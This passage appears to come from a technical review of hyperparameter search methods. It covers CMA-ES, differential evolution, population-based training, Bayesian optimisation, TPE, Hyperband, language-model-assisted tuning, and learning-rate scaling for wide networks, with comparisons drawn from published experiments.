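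The covariance matrix C adapts to the shape of the loss around the mean. Hansen explains that on a quadratic loss, the ideal C is proportional to the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In the toy problem, the second derivatives are 2 for x and 0.02 for d, so the ideal distribution has 100 times as much variance in d as in x and is ten times as wide in d. A difference of one layer matters as much as a difference of 0.1 in the base-10 logarithm of the learning rate. If two settings trade off against each other, as depth and aspect ratio may, C acquires a negative correlation between them, and the candidates spread along the line of good combinations. The swap that ruined both children in the earlier example does not occur.

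The search needs many generations to learn this shape. Hansen's default population is 4 plus three times the natural logarithm of the number of hyperparameters, rounded down, which gives 6 for two hyperparameters and 11 for 13. A covariance matrix for 13 hyperparameters has 91 separate entries, and with the default learning rates the rule above replaces only about 2.5% of C per generation. After 26 generations, or 286 trials, about half the weight is still on the initial matrix. The mean and the step size adapt much faster, so they probably contribute more than the covariance to a search of this length.

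CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so a failed trial has the same effect whether the program records its loss as 10 or 100. Hansen says that step-size control prevents the distribution from shrinking prematurely, but that the search can still end in a local optimum, a configuration better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Larger populations make this less likely but usually converge more slowly. The step-size rule can also fail to find a near-optimal step size when the objective is very noisy.

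CMA-ES can treat whole numbers with a wide range as continuous if the program rounds them before each trial. Unordered categories do not fit naturally into a normal distribution, but users still apply CMA-ES to mixed problems when its other properties matter more. *Dark Quest II* (2026) trains a neural network to predict how matter clusters under different cosmological assumptions. It uses CMA-ES to search a mixed space with strong interactions between hyperparameters and noisy scores, because all the candidates in a generation can train at once.

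### Differential evolution

Differential evolution takes its step sizes from the population itself. For each member, the program picks three others, a, b and c, and computes

v = a + F(b − c)

where F is a constant, often between 0.5 and 1. It then builds a challenger by taking some values from v and the rest from the current member. The challenger replaces the member if its score is at least as good.

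In the toy problem, if a, b and c are D, B and C, and F is 0.5, then v has x = −1.2 + 0.5(−3.0 + 2.5) = −1.45 and d = 16 + 0.5(6 − 20) = 9. Its loss is 0.31, so if the challenger takes both values from v, it replaces E, whose loss was 2.26. The differences b − c are large while the population is spread out and shrink as it closes in on a good region, so the mutation width doesn't need a schedule. But if the population collapses too early, the steps also shrink to almost nothing. Differences between category codes are meaningless, so categories need separate treatment here too.

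Differential evolution has been most useful for hyperparameters as a component of other methods. Hyperband, for example, starts many short training runs and continues only the promising ones. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) reports that Awad and colleagues improved Hyperband's results by proposing configurations with differential evolution instead of Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past scores. A later system with a different statistical model did better still.

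### Comparisons with other searches

On small and easy problems, evolutionary search may gain nothing over a grid. *Contrasting the Hyperparameter Tuning Impact Across Software Defect Prediction Scenarios* (2025) studies models that predict which parts of a program contain bugs. It uses only grid search and random search because Tantithamthavorn and colleagues had found no significant difference between grid search, random search, genetic algorithms and differential evolution on such models. We would expect this if a few trials are enough to find configurations that score about equally well.

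Ma'aitah, Idoko and colleagues (2025) are more favourable to evolutionary search in *Evaluation of Hyperparameter Optimization Techniques in Deep Learning*. They tuned a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and preferred a genetic algorithm and simulated annealing to grid and random search because they balanced accuracy and running time better. The genetic algorithm reached 98.60% accuracy. With 10,000 test images, the choice of images alone gives that figure a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points, so results on this task can hardly distinguish one competent search from another.

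Loshchilov and Hutter (2016), in *CMA-ES for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, give a better idea of how many trials an evolutionary search needs. They tuned 19 hyperparameters of a convolutional network, also on MNIST, with 30 GPUs and a population of 30. Each trial lasted 30 minutes, and 1,000 trials, or about 33 generations, took 17 hours. The strongest competitor was TPE (the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator), which models where good and bad configurations lie and samples accordingly. CMA-ES overtook TPE only after about 200 trials, or roughly seven generations. By the end, most of CMA-ES's recent candidates had validation errors below 0.4%.

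In a second experiment, Loshchilov and Hutter ran five-minute trials one at a time. The first 30 candidates from CMA-ES, which are random draws from its initial distribution, were as good as the first 30 from Spearmint, a Bayesian optimiser. They concluded that with so few trials, most sequential methods were no more efficient than random sampling, although TPE was an exception. They suggest that Bayesian methods often do best with fewer than ten trials per hyperparameter and CMA-ES with more. They call the experiment a toy example, and it had no separate random search at 1,000 trials, so it is better evidence for the rough size of this threshold than for an exact ranking of the methods.

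### Population-based training

All the methods so far train each model from the beginning with fixed settings. Population-based training (PBT), which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced, changes the settings during training. It works as follows:

1. A population of models starts training in parallel, each with its own random weights and hyperparameters.
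2. After a set number of steps, the program scores each model on the objective.
3. Each model in the bottom 20% discards its weights and hyperparameters and copies those of a random model in the top 20%.
4. The program perturbs the copied hyperparameters, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues from the copied weights.

The final best model is trained with a schedule of hyperparameter values, such as a learning rate that falls as training goes on, so no single configuration describes it. With enough machines, the search takes about as long as one training run, though a population of 32 uses the computation of 32 runs. The basic method can't search over network depth, because a model can only copy weights that fit its own architecture.

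Jaderberg and colleagues first tested PBT on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They compared it with random search using the same number of models and training steps. On 15 tasks in a three-dimensional maze-like environment, the best agent averaged 93% of human performance with random search and 106% with PBT, using a population of 40. On four Atari games, the average rose from 147% to 181% with 80 agents. The gain on StarCraft II tasks was smaller, from 36% to 39% with 30 agents. For English-to-German translation, they compared PBT with a heavily tuned schedule instead. PBT raised the test score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.30 to 22.65.

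On the maze tasks, copying both the weights and the hyperparameters helped more than copying either alone. Training from scratch with PBT's final hyperparameters also did worse than PBT, so changing them during training mattered. Populations of ten or fewer gave variable and sometimes poor results, while 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains.

### Why population-based training can be short-sighted

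PBT rates a setting by how much it improves the score over the next stretch of training, so it can favour settings that lead to a worse final result. For example, lowering the learning rate usually improves the score at once, because the weights stop jumping around and settle into the nearest good solution. Keeping it high for longer often leads to a better solution in the end, but models whose rate drops early score higher when PBT compares them, and it replaces the others with their copies.

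In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) measured how much accuracy PBT lost on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, using 50 models and tuning only the learning rate. Networks trained with the schedule PBT found averaged 71.7% test accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule. Their own variant of PBT reached 76.5%. It adds groups in which it selects models by how fast they improve after switching to the next group's settings, which favours weights with long-term potential.

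Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, found that the ranking of PBT and random search can reverse as training continues. They trained 32 agents on simulated walking and running tasks, repeated everything with seven seeds, and let PBT copy and perturb every million steps. The rewards, where higher is better, were:

| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million steps | Random search, 1 billion steps | PBT, 1 billion steps |
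|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 |

After 50 million steps, population-based training (PBT) was ahead of random search on three of the five tasks and almost level on a fourth. After a billion steps, random search was ahead on four. PBT barely improved on Walker2D between those two points.

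To separate the effect of tuning hyperparameters from that of copying weights, Doulazmi and colleagues also gave all 32 agents the same fixed hyperparameters and let PBT copy only weights. On some tasks this alone beat 32 independent runs, because an agent that happened to find a good way of moving passed it on to the others. On others it did worse because the agents became nearly identical. Unlike the seed noise that misleads a genetic algorithm, this kind of luck produces weights that really are better, and copying preserves the advantage. But when PBT also tunes hyperparameters, it copies a lucky agent's hyperparameters along with its weights, whether or not they contributed, so the resulting schedule is weaker evidence of good settings than the final score suggests.

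Copying less often reduces both problems, but bad settings then survive longer. The best interval in these experiments was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah. Doulazmi and colleagues therefore divided the 32 agents into four groups with different intervals and let the groups exchange agents. This version beat PBT and random search on all five tasks after a billion steps.

More sophisticated ways of choosing new hyperparameters do not remove PBT's short-sightedness. *To be greedy, or not to be* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) compared five variants of PBT and found that those using Bayesian optimisation tended to be greedier than the rest. This helped when short-term gains led to good final results and hurt otherwise, and no variant was best in both cases. Later that year, Chebykin and colleagues published an iterated version that starts with a short interval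 and restarts with a longer one whenever progress slows. With a budget of only eight full training runs on each of eight tasks, it matched or beat the five older variants and random search on average.

### Population-based training of language models

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applied PBT to reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. It compared a population of eight language models with eight independent runs that used the same total computation. On a collection of logic puzzles, each method used about 2,100 GPU-hours.

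This version of PBT copies models much less often than the original because small validation sets give noisy scores. A model can change only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best by more than a threshold. It mutates its hyperparameters if the gap is moderate and copies a better model's weights if the gap is larger. After copying, it takes each hyperparameter from itself or the donor with equal probability, a form of crossover, and then mutates the result. For categorical settings, such as the choice between two training objectives, mutation picks another option at random. Both objectives remained in the population throughout the puzzle experiment.

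The table gives test accuracy on the puzzles in the last fifth of training. "Selected model" is the one with the best validation score.

| Method | Tuned start: average | Tuned start: selected model | Poor start: average | Poor start: selected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight independent runs | 75.40% | 78.00% | 40.87% | 45.86% |
| PBT, copying without mutation | 77.73% | 77.76% | 70.07% | 70.47% |
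| PBT, copying and mutation | 77.59% | 78.12% | 76.40% | 76.74% |

For someone who already has well-tuned settings and needs one good model, PBT raises the result only from 78.00% to 78.12%. The average improves more, because copying improves the weak runs. From the poor start, PBT improves the selected model by about 31 points and comes within 1.3 points of the independent runs with hand-tuned settings. It thus achieved most of the improvement from manual tuning, which had taken Xu and colleagues a series of earlier training runs.

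However, the poor start is an easy test for PBT. The researchers deliberately chose one bad configuration for all eight independent runs, so the baseline could not search. Eight different random configurations would have been a stronger baseline.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether PBT had merely found a better fixed configuration. On a mixture of mathematics, science, programming and other tasks, they combined the population's final settings into one configuration and trained eight new models with it from scratch. These models beat the original independent runs but not PBT. The settings that PBT finds can therefore be worth reusing, but part of its advantage comes from copying weights and changing settings during training.

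## Choosing a search method for a fixed computing budget

A search can get more out of a fixed budget by choosing each configuration more carefully or by using less computation on the bad ones. Evolutionary search and Bayesian optimisation take the first approach. Successive halving and Hyperband take the second, stopping weak trials early. More recently, researchers have asked language models to propose configurations.

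### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation starts with a few random or quasi-random trials. The program then fits a surrogate, a model that predicts the score of any configuration and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It uses the surrogate to pick the configuration most worth trying, trains a model with it, adds the result to the data and fits the surrogate again. Searching the surrogate usually takes seconds, while each trial may take hours.

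The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar configurations get similar scores. Its prediction therefore depends most on the nearest trials, and its uncertainty grows with distance from them. Most programs also estimate how quickly the score changes along each hyperparameter. If a hyperparameter hardly affects the score, the surrogate predicts nearly the same score for configurations that differ only in that hyperparameter, so the search wastes few trials on varying it.

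The most common rule for picking the next trial is expected improvement. Let f⁺ be the lowest loss so far, and let μ(x) and σ(x) be the surrogate's predicted mean and standard deviation for configuration x. A trial with loss f(x) improves on the record by max(f⁺ − f(x), 0). Averaging this over the predicted normal distribution gives

EI(x) = (f⁺ − μ(x))Φ(z) + σ(x)φ(z), where z = (f⁺ − μ(x))/σ(x)

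Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. *Practical Efficient Global Optimization is No-regret* (2026) calls f⁺ − μ(x) the exploitation part, because it favours configurations predicted to perform well, and σ(x) the exploration part, because it favours those whose performance is uncertain.

Suppose the lowest loss in an autoresearch search is 0.980 BPB. Configuration A is close to the best configuration so far, and the surrogate predicts a loss of 0.979 for it, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Configuration B is in a region with few trials, and the surrogate predicts 0.985, with a standard deviation of 0.010. A has an 84% chance of beating the record and B only 31%. But B would improve the record by much more if it succeeded, so its expected improvement is 0.0020, compared with 0.0011 for A, and the program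 tries B.

*Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) points out that Jones and colleagues introduced this formula in 1998 for evaluations without noise. If seed noise made the best score so far look better than it should, the formula compares every candidate with a level that no configuration reliably reaches. One remedy is to set f⁺ to the lowest predicted mean among the configurations already tried.

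The method is also sequential, since each choice depends on the previous results. To use several machines at once, a program can give each unfinished trial a placeholder score and choose the next configuration as if that score were real. This keeps the machines from all testing the same region, but the choices are based on less information than in a sequential search.

### TPE

A Gaussian process predicts the score from the configuration. TPE instead models where good configurations lie and where bad ones lie. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, sets out the procedure:

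1. Run some random trials.
2. Put the best fraction γ of all trials so far in a good group and the others in a bad group.
3. Estimate a density l(x) from the good group and g(x) from the bad group. Each is a sum of small bumps, one centred on each trial, plus a broad distribution that covers the whole search space.
4. Draw candidates from l(x), and run a trial with the one that has the highest ratio l(x)/g(x).
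5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Bayes' rule explains the ratio. If a fraction γ of trials is good, the probability that a trial at x will be good is

P(good | x) = γl(x) / (γl(x) + (1 − γ)g(x))

which increases with l(x)/g(x). With γ = 0.15, a learning rate whose density is four times as high in the good group as in the bad group has a 41% chance of being good. If the ratio is 0.8, the chance is 12%.

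Bergstra and colleagues introduced TPE in 2011 and derived it from expected improvement. But under TPE's assumptions, expected improvement ranks candidates exactly as the probability of improvement does, so the size of a possible improvement doesn't affect the ranking. Watanabe therefore describes TPE as inclined to search near trials that have already done well. In the earlier example, a rule based on probability alone would have chosen A over B.

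TPE explores more when the good group is smaller, because a few bad results nearby are then enough to cancel a peak in l(x). Two standard settings for γ, the fraction of trials in the good group, are 0.15 and 0.25/√N, where N is the number of trials. After 100 trials, the first puts 15 trials in the good group and the second puts three.

TPE suits irregular search spaces because it can handle categorical and conditional hyperparameters. It uses scores only to sort trials into the two groups, so a failed trial with a score of 100 does no more damage than any other bad trial. Its main weakness is that the default version in Optuna, a widely used tuning package, models each hyperparameter separately. That version can learn that 12 layers is a good depth, but not that wide models need fewer layers. Optuna's multivariate option models hyperparameters jointly.

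### Successive halving with 27 configurations

Successive halving trains many configurations briefly, keeps the best, trains those for longer and repeats. Despite the name, programs often keep a third each time rather than half. Suppose that full training takes 27 hours on one GPU and that the program draws 27 random configurations:

| Round | Configurations | Hours each | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
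| 1 | 27 | 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | 27 |

The search takes 108 GPU-hours, compared with 729 for fully training all 27 configurations. If the program saves each model and resumes training instead of restarting, the total falls to 81.

The danger is that a configuration may start slowly and end well. Suppose the loss after t hours is 3.2 + 0.6/t for a fast starter and 3.0 + 1.8/t for a slow one:

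| | 1 hour | 3 hours | 9 hours | 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast starter | 3.80 | 3.40 | 3.27 | 3.22 |
| Slow starter | 4.80 | 3.60 | 3.20 | 3.07 |

The slow-starting configuration overtakes the fast-starting one after six hours, but the program discards it after the first hour if nine of the other configurations behave like the fast one.

Some hyperparameters have no effect until late in training. In autoresearch, WARMDOWN_RATIO sets the share of the run during which the learning rate falls. Its maximum is 0.8, so no value can affect the first 5.4 hours of a 27-hour run. Successive halving would therefore make its first two cuts with no information about this setting.

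### Hyperband

Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, addressed this risk by running successive halving several times with different starting points, which they call brackets. With a maximum of 27 hours and a third of the configurations surviving each round, their algorithm gives:

| Bracket | Configurations × hours in each round | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 × 1, 9 × 3, 3 × 9, 1 × 27 | 108 |
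| 2 | 12 × 3, 4 × 9, 1 × 27 | 99 |
| 3 | 6 × 9, 2 × 27 | 108 |
| 4 | 4 × 27 | 108 |

The last bracket is ordinary random search. In total, Hyperband tries 49 configurations in 423 GPU-hours, which would be enough for only 15 full trials. A configuration that starts slowly does well in bracket 3, where the first cut comes after nine hours. But each bracket draws new configurations, so Hyperband doesn't retry the one that bracket 1 discarded. It only has a chance of finding a similar one among the ten configurations in the last two brackets.

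Li and colleagues also explain that early stopping is safe when a program can rank configurations reliably. It can do this for two configurations once each one's current loss is sure to be within half the difference between their final losses. Nobody knows the final losses in advance, but a researcher can train a few random configurations to the end and check whether their early ranking matches the final one.

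In their main experiment, Li and colleagues tuned eight hyperparameters of a convolutional network on three image collections, with a budget of 50 full trials per search. Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search. Only Hyperband and a Bayesian method with its own early-stopping rule consistently beat a random search with twice the budget, and the Bayesian method beat Hyperband on photographs of house numbers. On the other two collections, repeating only the most aggressive bracket worked best, so settings that start slowly but finish well can't have been a serious problem there. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, a less aggressive bracket worked best.

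Early stopping can also be combined with model-based search. BOHB, introduced by Falkner and colleagues in 2018, chooses the configurations for Hyperband with a TPE-style model instead of random draws.

### The 2020 black-box optimisation challenge

Although Bayesian optimisation was well established by 2020, few researchers used it. A survey of papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020 found that at least 80% tuned hyperparameters, but only 6% or 7% used anything more advanced than manual tuning, grid search or random search. Turner, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*, describe a contest they organised to change this.

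The 65 teams submitted search programs, which the organisers ran on 60 tuning problems the teams had never seen. The problems involved standard models such as decision trees, logistic regression and small neural networks. Each program could test 128 configurations, in 16 rounds of eight. A score of 0 meant doing no better than a single random guess, and 100 meant always finding the best known configuration.

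Of the 65 teams, 61 beat random search, and all of the top 20 used a surrogate model. The organisers also ran several public packages with their default settings and calculated how many random trials would have matched each score:

| Search program | Score | Equivalent random trials |
|---|---|---|
| Winning entry (Huawei) | 93.5 | 15,512 |
| TuRBO (Gaussian processes in a local region) | 88.9 | 2,756 |
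| Scikit-Optimize (Gaussian process) | 88.1 | 2,114 |
| Hyperopt (TPE) | 82.4 | 477 |
| pycma (CMA-ES) | 78.7 | 220 |
| Random search | 75.8 | 128 |

The winner did as well in 128 trials as random search would have done in about 121 times as many. An ordinary user should expect a smaller gain. TPE with default settings did as well as random search with 3.7 times as many trials, and the best default package did as well as random search with about 22 times as many.

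The second-placed team, from NVIDIA, combined two methods, taking half of each round's configurations from TuRBO and half from Scikit-Optimize. It scored 92.9, about four points more than either package alone, apparently because one method could make progress on problems where the other got stuck.

CMA-ES had only 16 rounds, so its weak result fits Loshchilov and Hutter's finding that it needed about 200 trials to overtake TPE. Its median over runs was ahead of TPE's, 95.3 to 93.5, but its worst runs were bad enough to pull its mean below TPE's.

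Turner and colleagues set out to show that Bayesian optimisation was better, but they tested every program on hidden problems, and the choice of problems does not easily explain such a large gap. The contest is weaker evidence about neural networks that take hours to train, or about searches in which half the configurations crash.

### Nine methods on autoresearch

Ferreira and colleagues tested such a search in March 2026, using the 14 autoresearch hyperparameters. They compared nine methods, four of them classical (random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC). SMAC is a Bayesian method whose surrogate is a random forest, an average of many decision trees. Four other methods relied on a language model. Two were versions of LLAMBO, which use a language model as the surrogate. The other two were agents, one that proposed values for the 14 hyperparameters and one that rewrote `train.py`. The ninth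 method, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model.

Ferreira and colleagues ran each 24-hour search with three seeds. The main comparison used Qwen3.5-27B, a medium-sized model that anyone can download. They then reran the code-editing agent and Centaur with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

| Method | Best BPB (mean ± spread) | Trials | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 340 | 17% |
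| Centaur, Qwen 27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 334 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 317 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 302 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 431 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 336 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen 27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 324 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, original design | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 496 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 568 | 56% |
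| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 629 | 61% |
| Agent limited to 14 hyperparameters, Qwen 27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 289 | 1% |

TPE improved on the default score of about 0.991 by 0.014 BPB, or 1.4%, nearly four times the gain from random search. The agent limited to the 14 hyperparameters hardly improved on the default, because it made only tiny changes from one trial to the next. The same language model did much better when it could edit the code.

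### The role of memory failures

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding out-of-memory failures mattered more than trying a wide variety of configurations. TPE and CMA-ES learned from past failures which regions to avoid. The LLAMBO versions failed about as often as random search, although in the Optuna version this is partly because the program did not pass failed trials to the language model.

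The failures were quick, however, and used at most 2.7 of the 24 hours in a random search. Random search still had time to train about 250 models, compared with about 282 for TPE. Most of TPE's advantage must therefore come from choosing better configurations among those that fit in memory. SMAC's results support this, since it failed more than twice as often as CMA-ES and still had a slightly better average. Failures would matter far more if each one used up a whole trial, because random search would then have trained about 127 models and TPE about 256.

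### How Centaur works

In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes a configuration for every trial. In 30% of the trials, the program shows this proposal to a language model, together with the mean, step size and covariance matrix of CMA-ES, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. The language model can replace the proposal, and Qwen 27B always did. CMA-ES then updates its distribution from the result, whether or not the language model replaced its proposal.

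In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a device batch size of 61, a total batch size of 133,143 and full attention in every layer. The language model changed the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit GPUs, and chose an attention pattern that needed less computation. It also raised one of the learning rates. The revised configuration set a new best score for that search.

The language model's overall contribution is less clear. In the one search that Ferreira and colleagues analysed in detail, it chose 32% of the configurations but produced only 25% of the new records, so its trials set records less often than those of CMA-ES. Its proposals may still have helped by moving CMA-ES towards better regions. Results varied much less between seeds with Centaur than with CMA-ES alone, which suggests that the language model improved searches that were going badly.

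The share of trials given to the language model also matters. When it chose 80% of the configurations, the score with Qwen 27B worsened to 0.9902. At 10%, a model with 0.8 billion parameters reached 0.9744, almost the same as Opus 4.6 at 30%. That result comes from two seeds and from the best of several shares, but it weakens the case that Centaur needs a strong language model.

### Limits of the comparison

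Three seeds are enough to distinguish TPE from random search, whose means differ by about five standard errors, but not to distinguish the leading methods from one another. TPE and the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 differ by 0.0002 BPB, about a tenth of the standard error of that difference. Centaur with Opus 4.6 leads TPE by 0.0029 BPB, or about 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive at best with so few runs. The three CMA-ES searches ranged from 0.9741 to 0.9829 BPB, and the lower figure was the best of any single classical search.

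The 24 hours also exclude the time and cost of running the language model, including any fees for a commercial model. If each proposal took one minute, an agent that chose every configuration would complete 240 five-minute trials in 24 hours instead of 288, while Centaur would complete about 272.

None of the methods could stop a weak trial early, so the study gives no evidence about Hyperband or BOHB. It also left out Gaussian processes, which did best in the 2020 challenge. All the results come from five-minute training runs of one small model, and the language models could not look up research. Developers have since released stronger models than Opus 4.6, so the language-model methods would probably score higher with current models.

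### Later work on combining language models with classical search

One later result points the other way. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, needed to tune many small language models and compared TPE with proposals from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one of their configurations. The language model reached 0.9780 BPB on its tenth trial. TPE reached 0.9808 on its 22nd and had not improved by its 30th. (The data and training budget differ from those of autoresearch, so the scores are not comparable.)

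The search was about a tenth as long as those of Ferreira and colleagues. A short search favours a method that starts with knowledge, because TPE has to spend its first trials on random configurations. Stern and colleagues also gave the language model a summary of the training code and told it which three hyperparameters mattered most, which TPE could not use. This was a single comparison, with one search for each method.

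Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, gave a language model control of a Gaussian process surrogate. Their agent, Sara, can get predictions and proposals from the surrogate, narrow the search ranges, change the rule for choosing trials or override the surrogate. They tested it with ten seeds on neural networks for three data sets. The table shows the median gap to the best known result, so lower is better. Ax is a standard Bayesian optimisation package.

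| Data set | Quasi-random | Ax | LLAMBO | Centaur | Sara, Opus 4.8 | Sara, GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 2.29 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 2.78 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Covertype | 10.40 | 3.63 | 3.38 | 9.36 | 3.50 | 3.41 |
| Dionis | 12.52 | 3.01 | 4.95 | 15.57 | 2.60 | 2.42 |

Centaur, the best method on autoresearch, did worse than quasi-random search on two of the three. Brunzema and colleagues suggest that its initial CMA-ES trials, which run before the language model contributes, slow it down. Sara beat Ax mainly because it had a description of the problem in ordinary language, which led it to sensible settings from the start. On artificial functions without a description, Sara did about as well as Ax, and LLAMBO and Centaur sometimes did worse than random sampling.

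These artificial tests need care, because language models may have seen the standard functions in their training data. Brunzema and colleagues found that Sara and LLAMBO could solve some of them in a single trial until the researchers renamed the variables and moved the optimum. *Do Language Models Provide Useful Priors for Autonomous Scientific Search?* used a shifted function and found that a language model alone beat random search but trailed TPE by a wide margin. Combining the language model with TPE gave the best average, though the combination's results varied widely over five seeds.

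Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Better Together, in the Right Order*, tested whether a language model should choose configurations before or after a classical program. They used 105 optimisation tasks, mostly from software engineering, with 20 evaluations per search. In their method, SNAP2, a simple classical program chooses the first ten configurations and a language model chooses the last ten. SNAP2 was among the best methods on 85% of the tasks, compared with 75% for the language model alone, 71% for the classical program alone and at most 74% for methods in which the language model went first.

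This seems to conflict with Sara, which benefits most from the language model's knowledge at the start. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A language model's training data includes a great deal about learning rates and batch sizes, but probably less about good settings for an obscure software system, so there the model needs some results before it can make useful proposals.

A language model can also help by encoding configurations instead of proposing them. In *A Language-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Efficient LoRA Hyperparameter Search*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) tuned LoRA, a method that adapts a large language model by training a small set of added weights. They described each configuration in words, used a language model to turn the description into a list of numbers, and fitted a Gaussian process to those numbers. In about 30 trials from a space of some 45,000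 configurations, they found settings that performed more than 20% better than standard ones. They also saved computation, much as early stopping does, by training on only 10% of the data during the search.

### Counting the cost of proposals

A fair comparison counts the computation each method uses to choose configurations as well as to test them. In the experiments of Srinivasan and Menzies, a SNAP2 search used 19,000 tokens and took 111 seconds, while the classical program took 0.04 seconds and used no tokens. On average, SNAP2 closed 75.8% of the gap between a typical configuration and the best one, and the classical program closed 73.0%. If each of the 20 trials takes five minutes, the extra 111 seconds lengthen the search by about 2%, so the small gain may be worthwhile. If a trial takes a fraction of a second, the classical program could run hundreds more trials in that time.

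Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that ignoring the number of tokens each program uses can distort a comparison. They compared evolutionary searches, in which a language model repeatedly edits the best programs found so far, with asking the model for new programs from scratch. One edit used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompt included earlier programs, while one new program used 4,000 to 6,000. Comparisons with equal numbers of programs had therefore given evolution about six times the token budget.

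With equal tokens, evolution led by 5% or less on 11 of 15 combinations of task and method and was slightly behind on another. It led by 23% to 28% on the remaining three, all on the same geometry problem. Its scores were still rising when the comparison ended, so its advantage might grow with a larger budget. These searches were over programs, not hyperparameters, but the same token accounting applies to any method whose prompts grow with the number of past trials.

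### A decision table

The first step is to work out how many full trials the budget allows. The second is to find how many of them must run at the same time, since a method that learns from past results needs several rounds. The table gives starting points based on the evidence in this and the previous sections. Its numbers are rough, and a row applies only if most of its conditions hold.

| Hyperparameters | Cost per trial | Parallel machines | Noise | Method to start with |
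|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Low enough to cover the grid | Any number | Repeat each value and average | Grid search |
| 3 or more, with uncertain ranges | Any | Any number, even one per trial | Retrain the best few | Quasi-random or random search |
| Up to about 20, mostly numerical | High: 20 to 200 trials affordable | 1 to about 8 | Compare predicted means, not single scores | Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process |
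| Up to a few dozen, some categorical or conditional | Moderate: 50 to several hundred trials | 1 to a few dozen | A lucky score has limited influence | TPE |
| About 10 or more, mostly numerical and interacting | Low: several hundred trials or more | 10 or more, one per member of a generation | Use a larger population | CMA-ES |
| Any number | High, but early scores predict final ones | Several or more | Early differences must exceed the noise | Hyperband, or BOHB |
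| Any number, with well-known meanings | Very high: fewer than about 30 trials | 1 or a few | Retrain the winner and the default | A language model combined with a classical method |
| A few that should change during training | High: about one full run per machine | 20 to 40 | Compare models less often | Population-based training |

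## Tuning a model too large to train many times

The search methods compared so far all need repeated trials of the model itself. Developers of a large language model can usually train it only once at full size, since even 60 random trials would take 60 times as much computation as the final run. They therefore search on smaller proxy models and use the results to predict good settings for the large target model. One approach changes how the network is initialised and updated so that the same settings work best at every size. Another fits a formula to the best settings of many small models and extrapolates to the target.

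### Why a small model's learning rate fails in a wide one

A network's width is the number of values each layer passes to the next. A neuron with n inputs computes w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms partly cancel, and the sum is typically about √n times as large as one term. Programs therefore draw the weights with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which keeps the output near 1 at any width.

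Training upsets this balance because the updates to the n weights all push the output in the same direction, so they don't cancel. Adam and AdamW move each weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the width, so if the inputs are about 1 in size, one step changes the output by about nη. With η = 0.001, this is about 0.26 in a layer 256 wide and 4.1 in a layer 4,096 wide.

Plain gradient descent has a similar problem. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) used it to train a small image classifier at widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten across these widths, and the rate that worked best for the narrowest network gave very poor results in the widest.

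Lowering the learning rate for the whole network does not solve this. The model looks up its word embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers, rather than computing them as a sum over its width, so one step changes them by about η however wide the model is. A rate low enough for the hidden layers of a very wide model would leave the embeddings almost untrained.

### Maximal update parametrisation

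Maximal update parametrisation (μP) gives each type of layer its own scaling rule, so that one training step changes every layer's output by about the same amount at any width. For the weight matrices between hidden layers, trained with Adam, the rules are

initial variance = σ²/n

learning rate = η₀ × n₀/n

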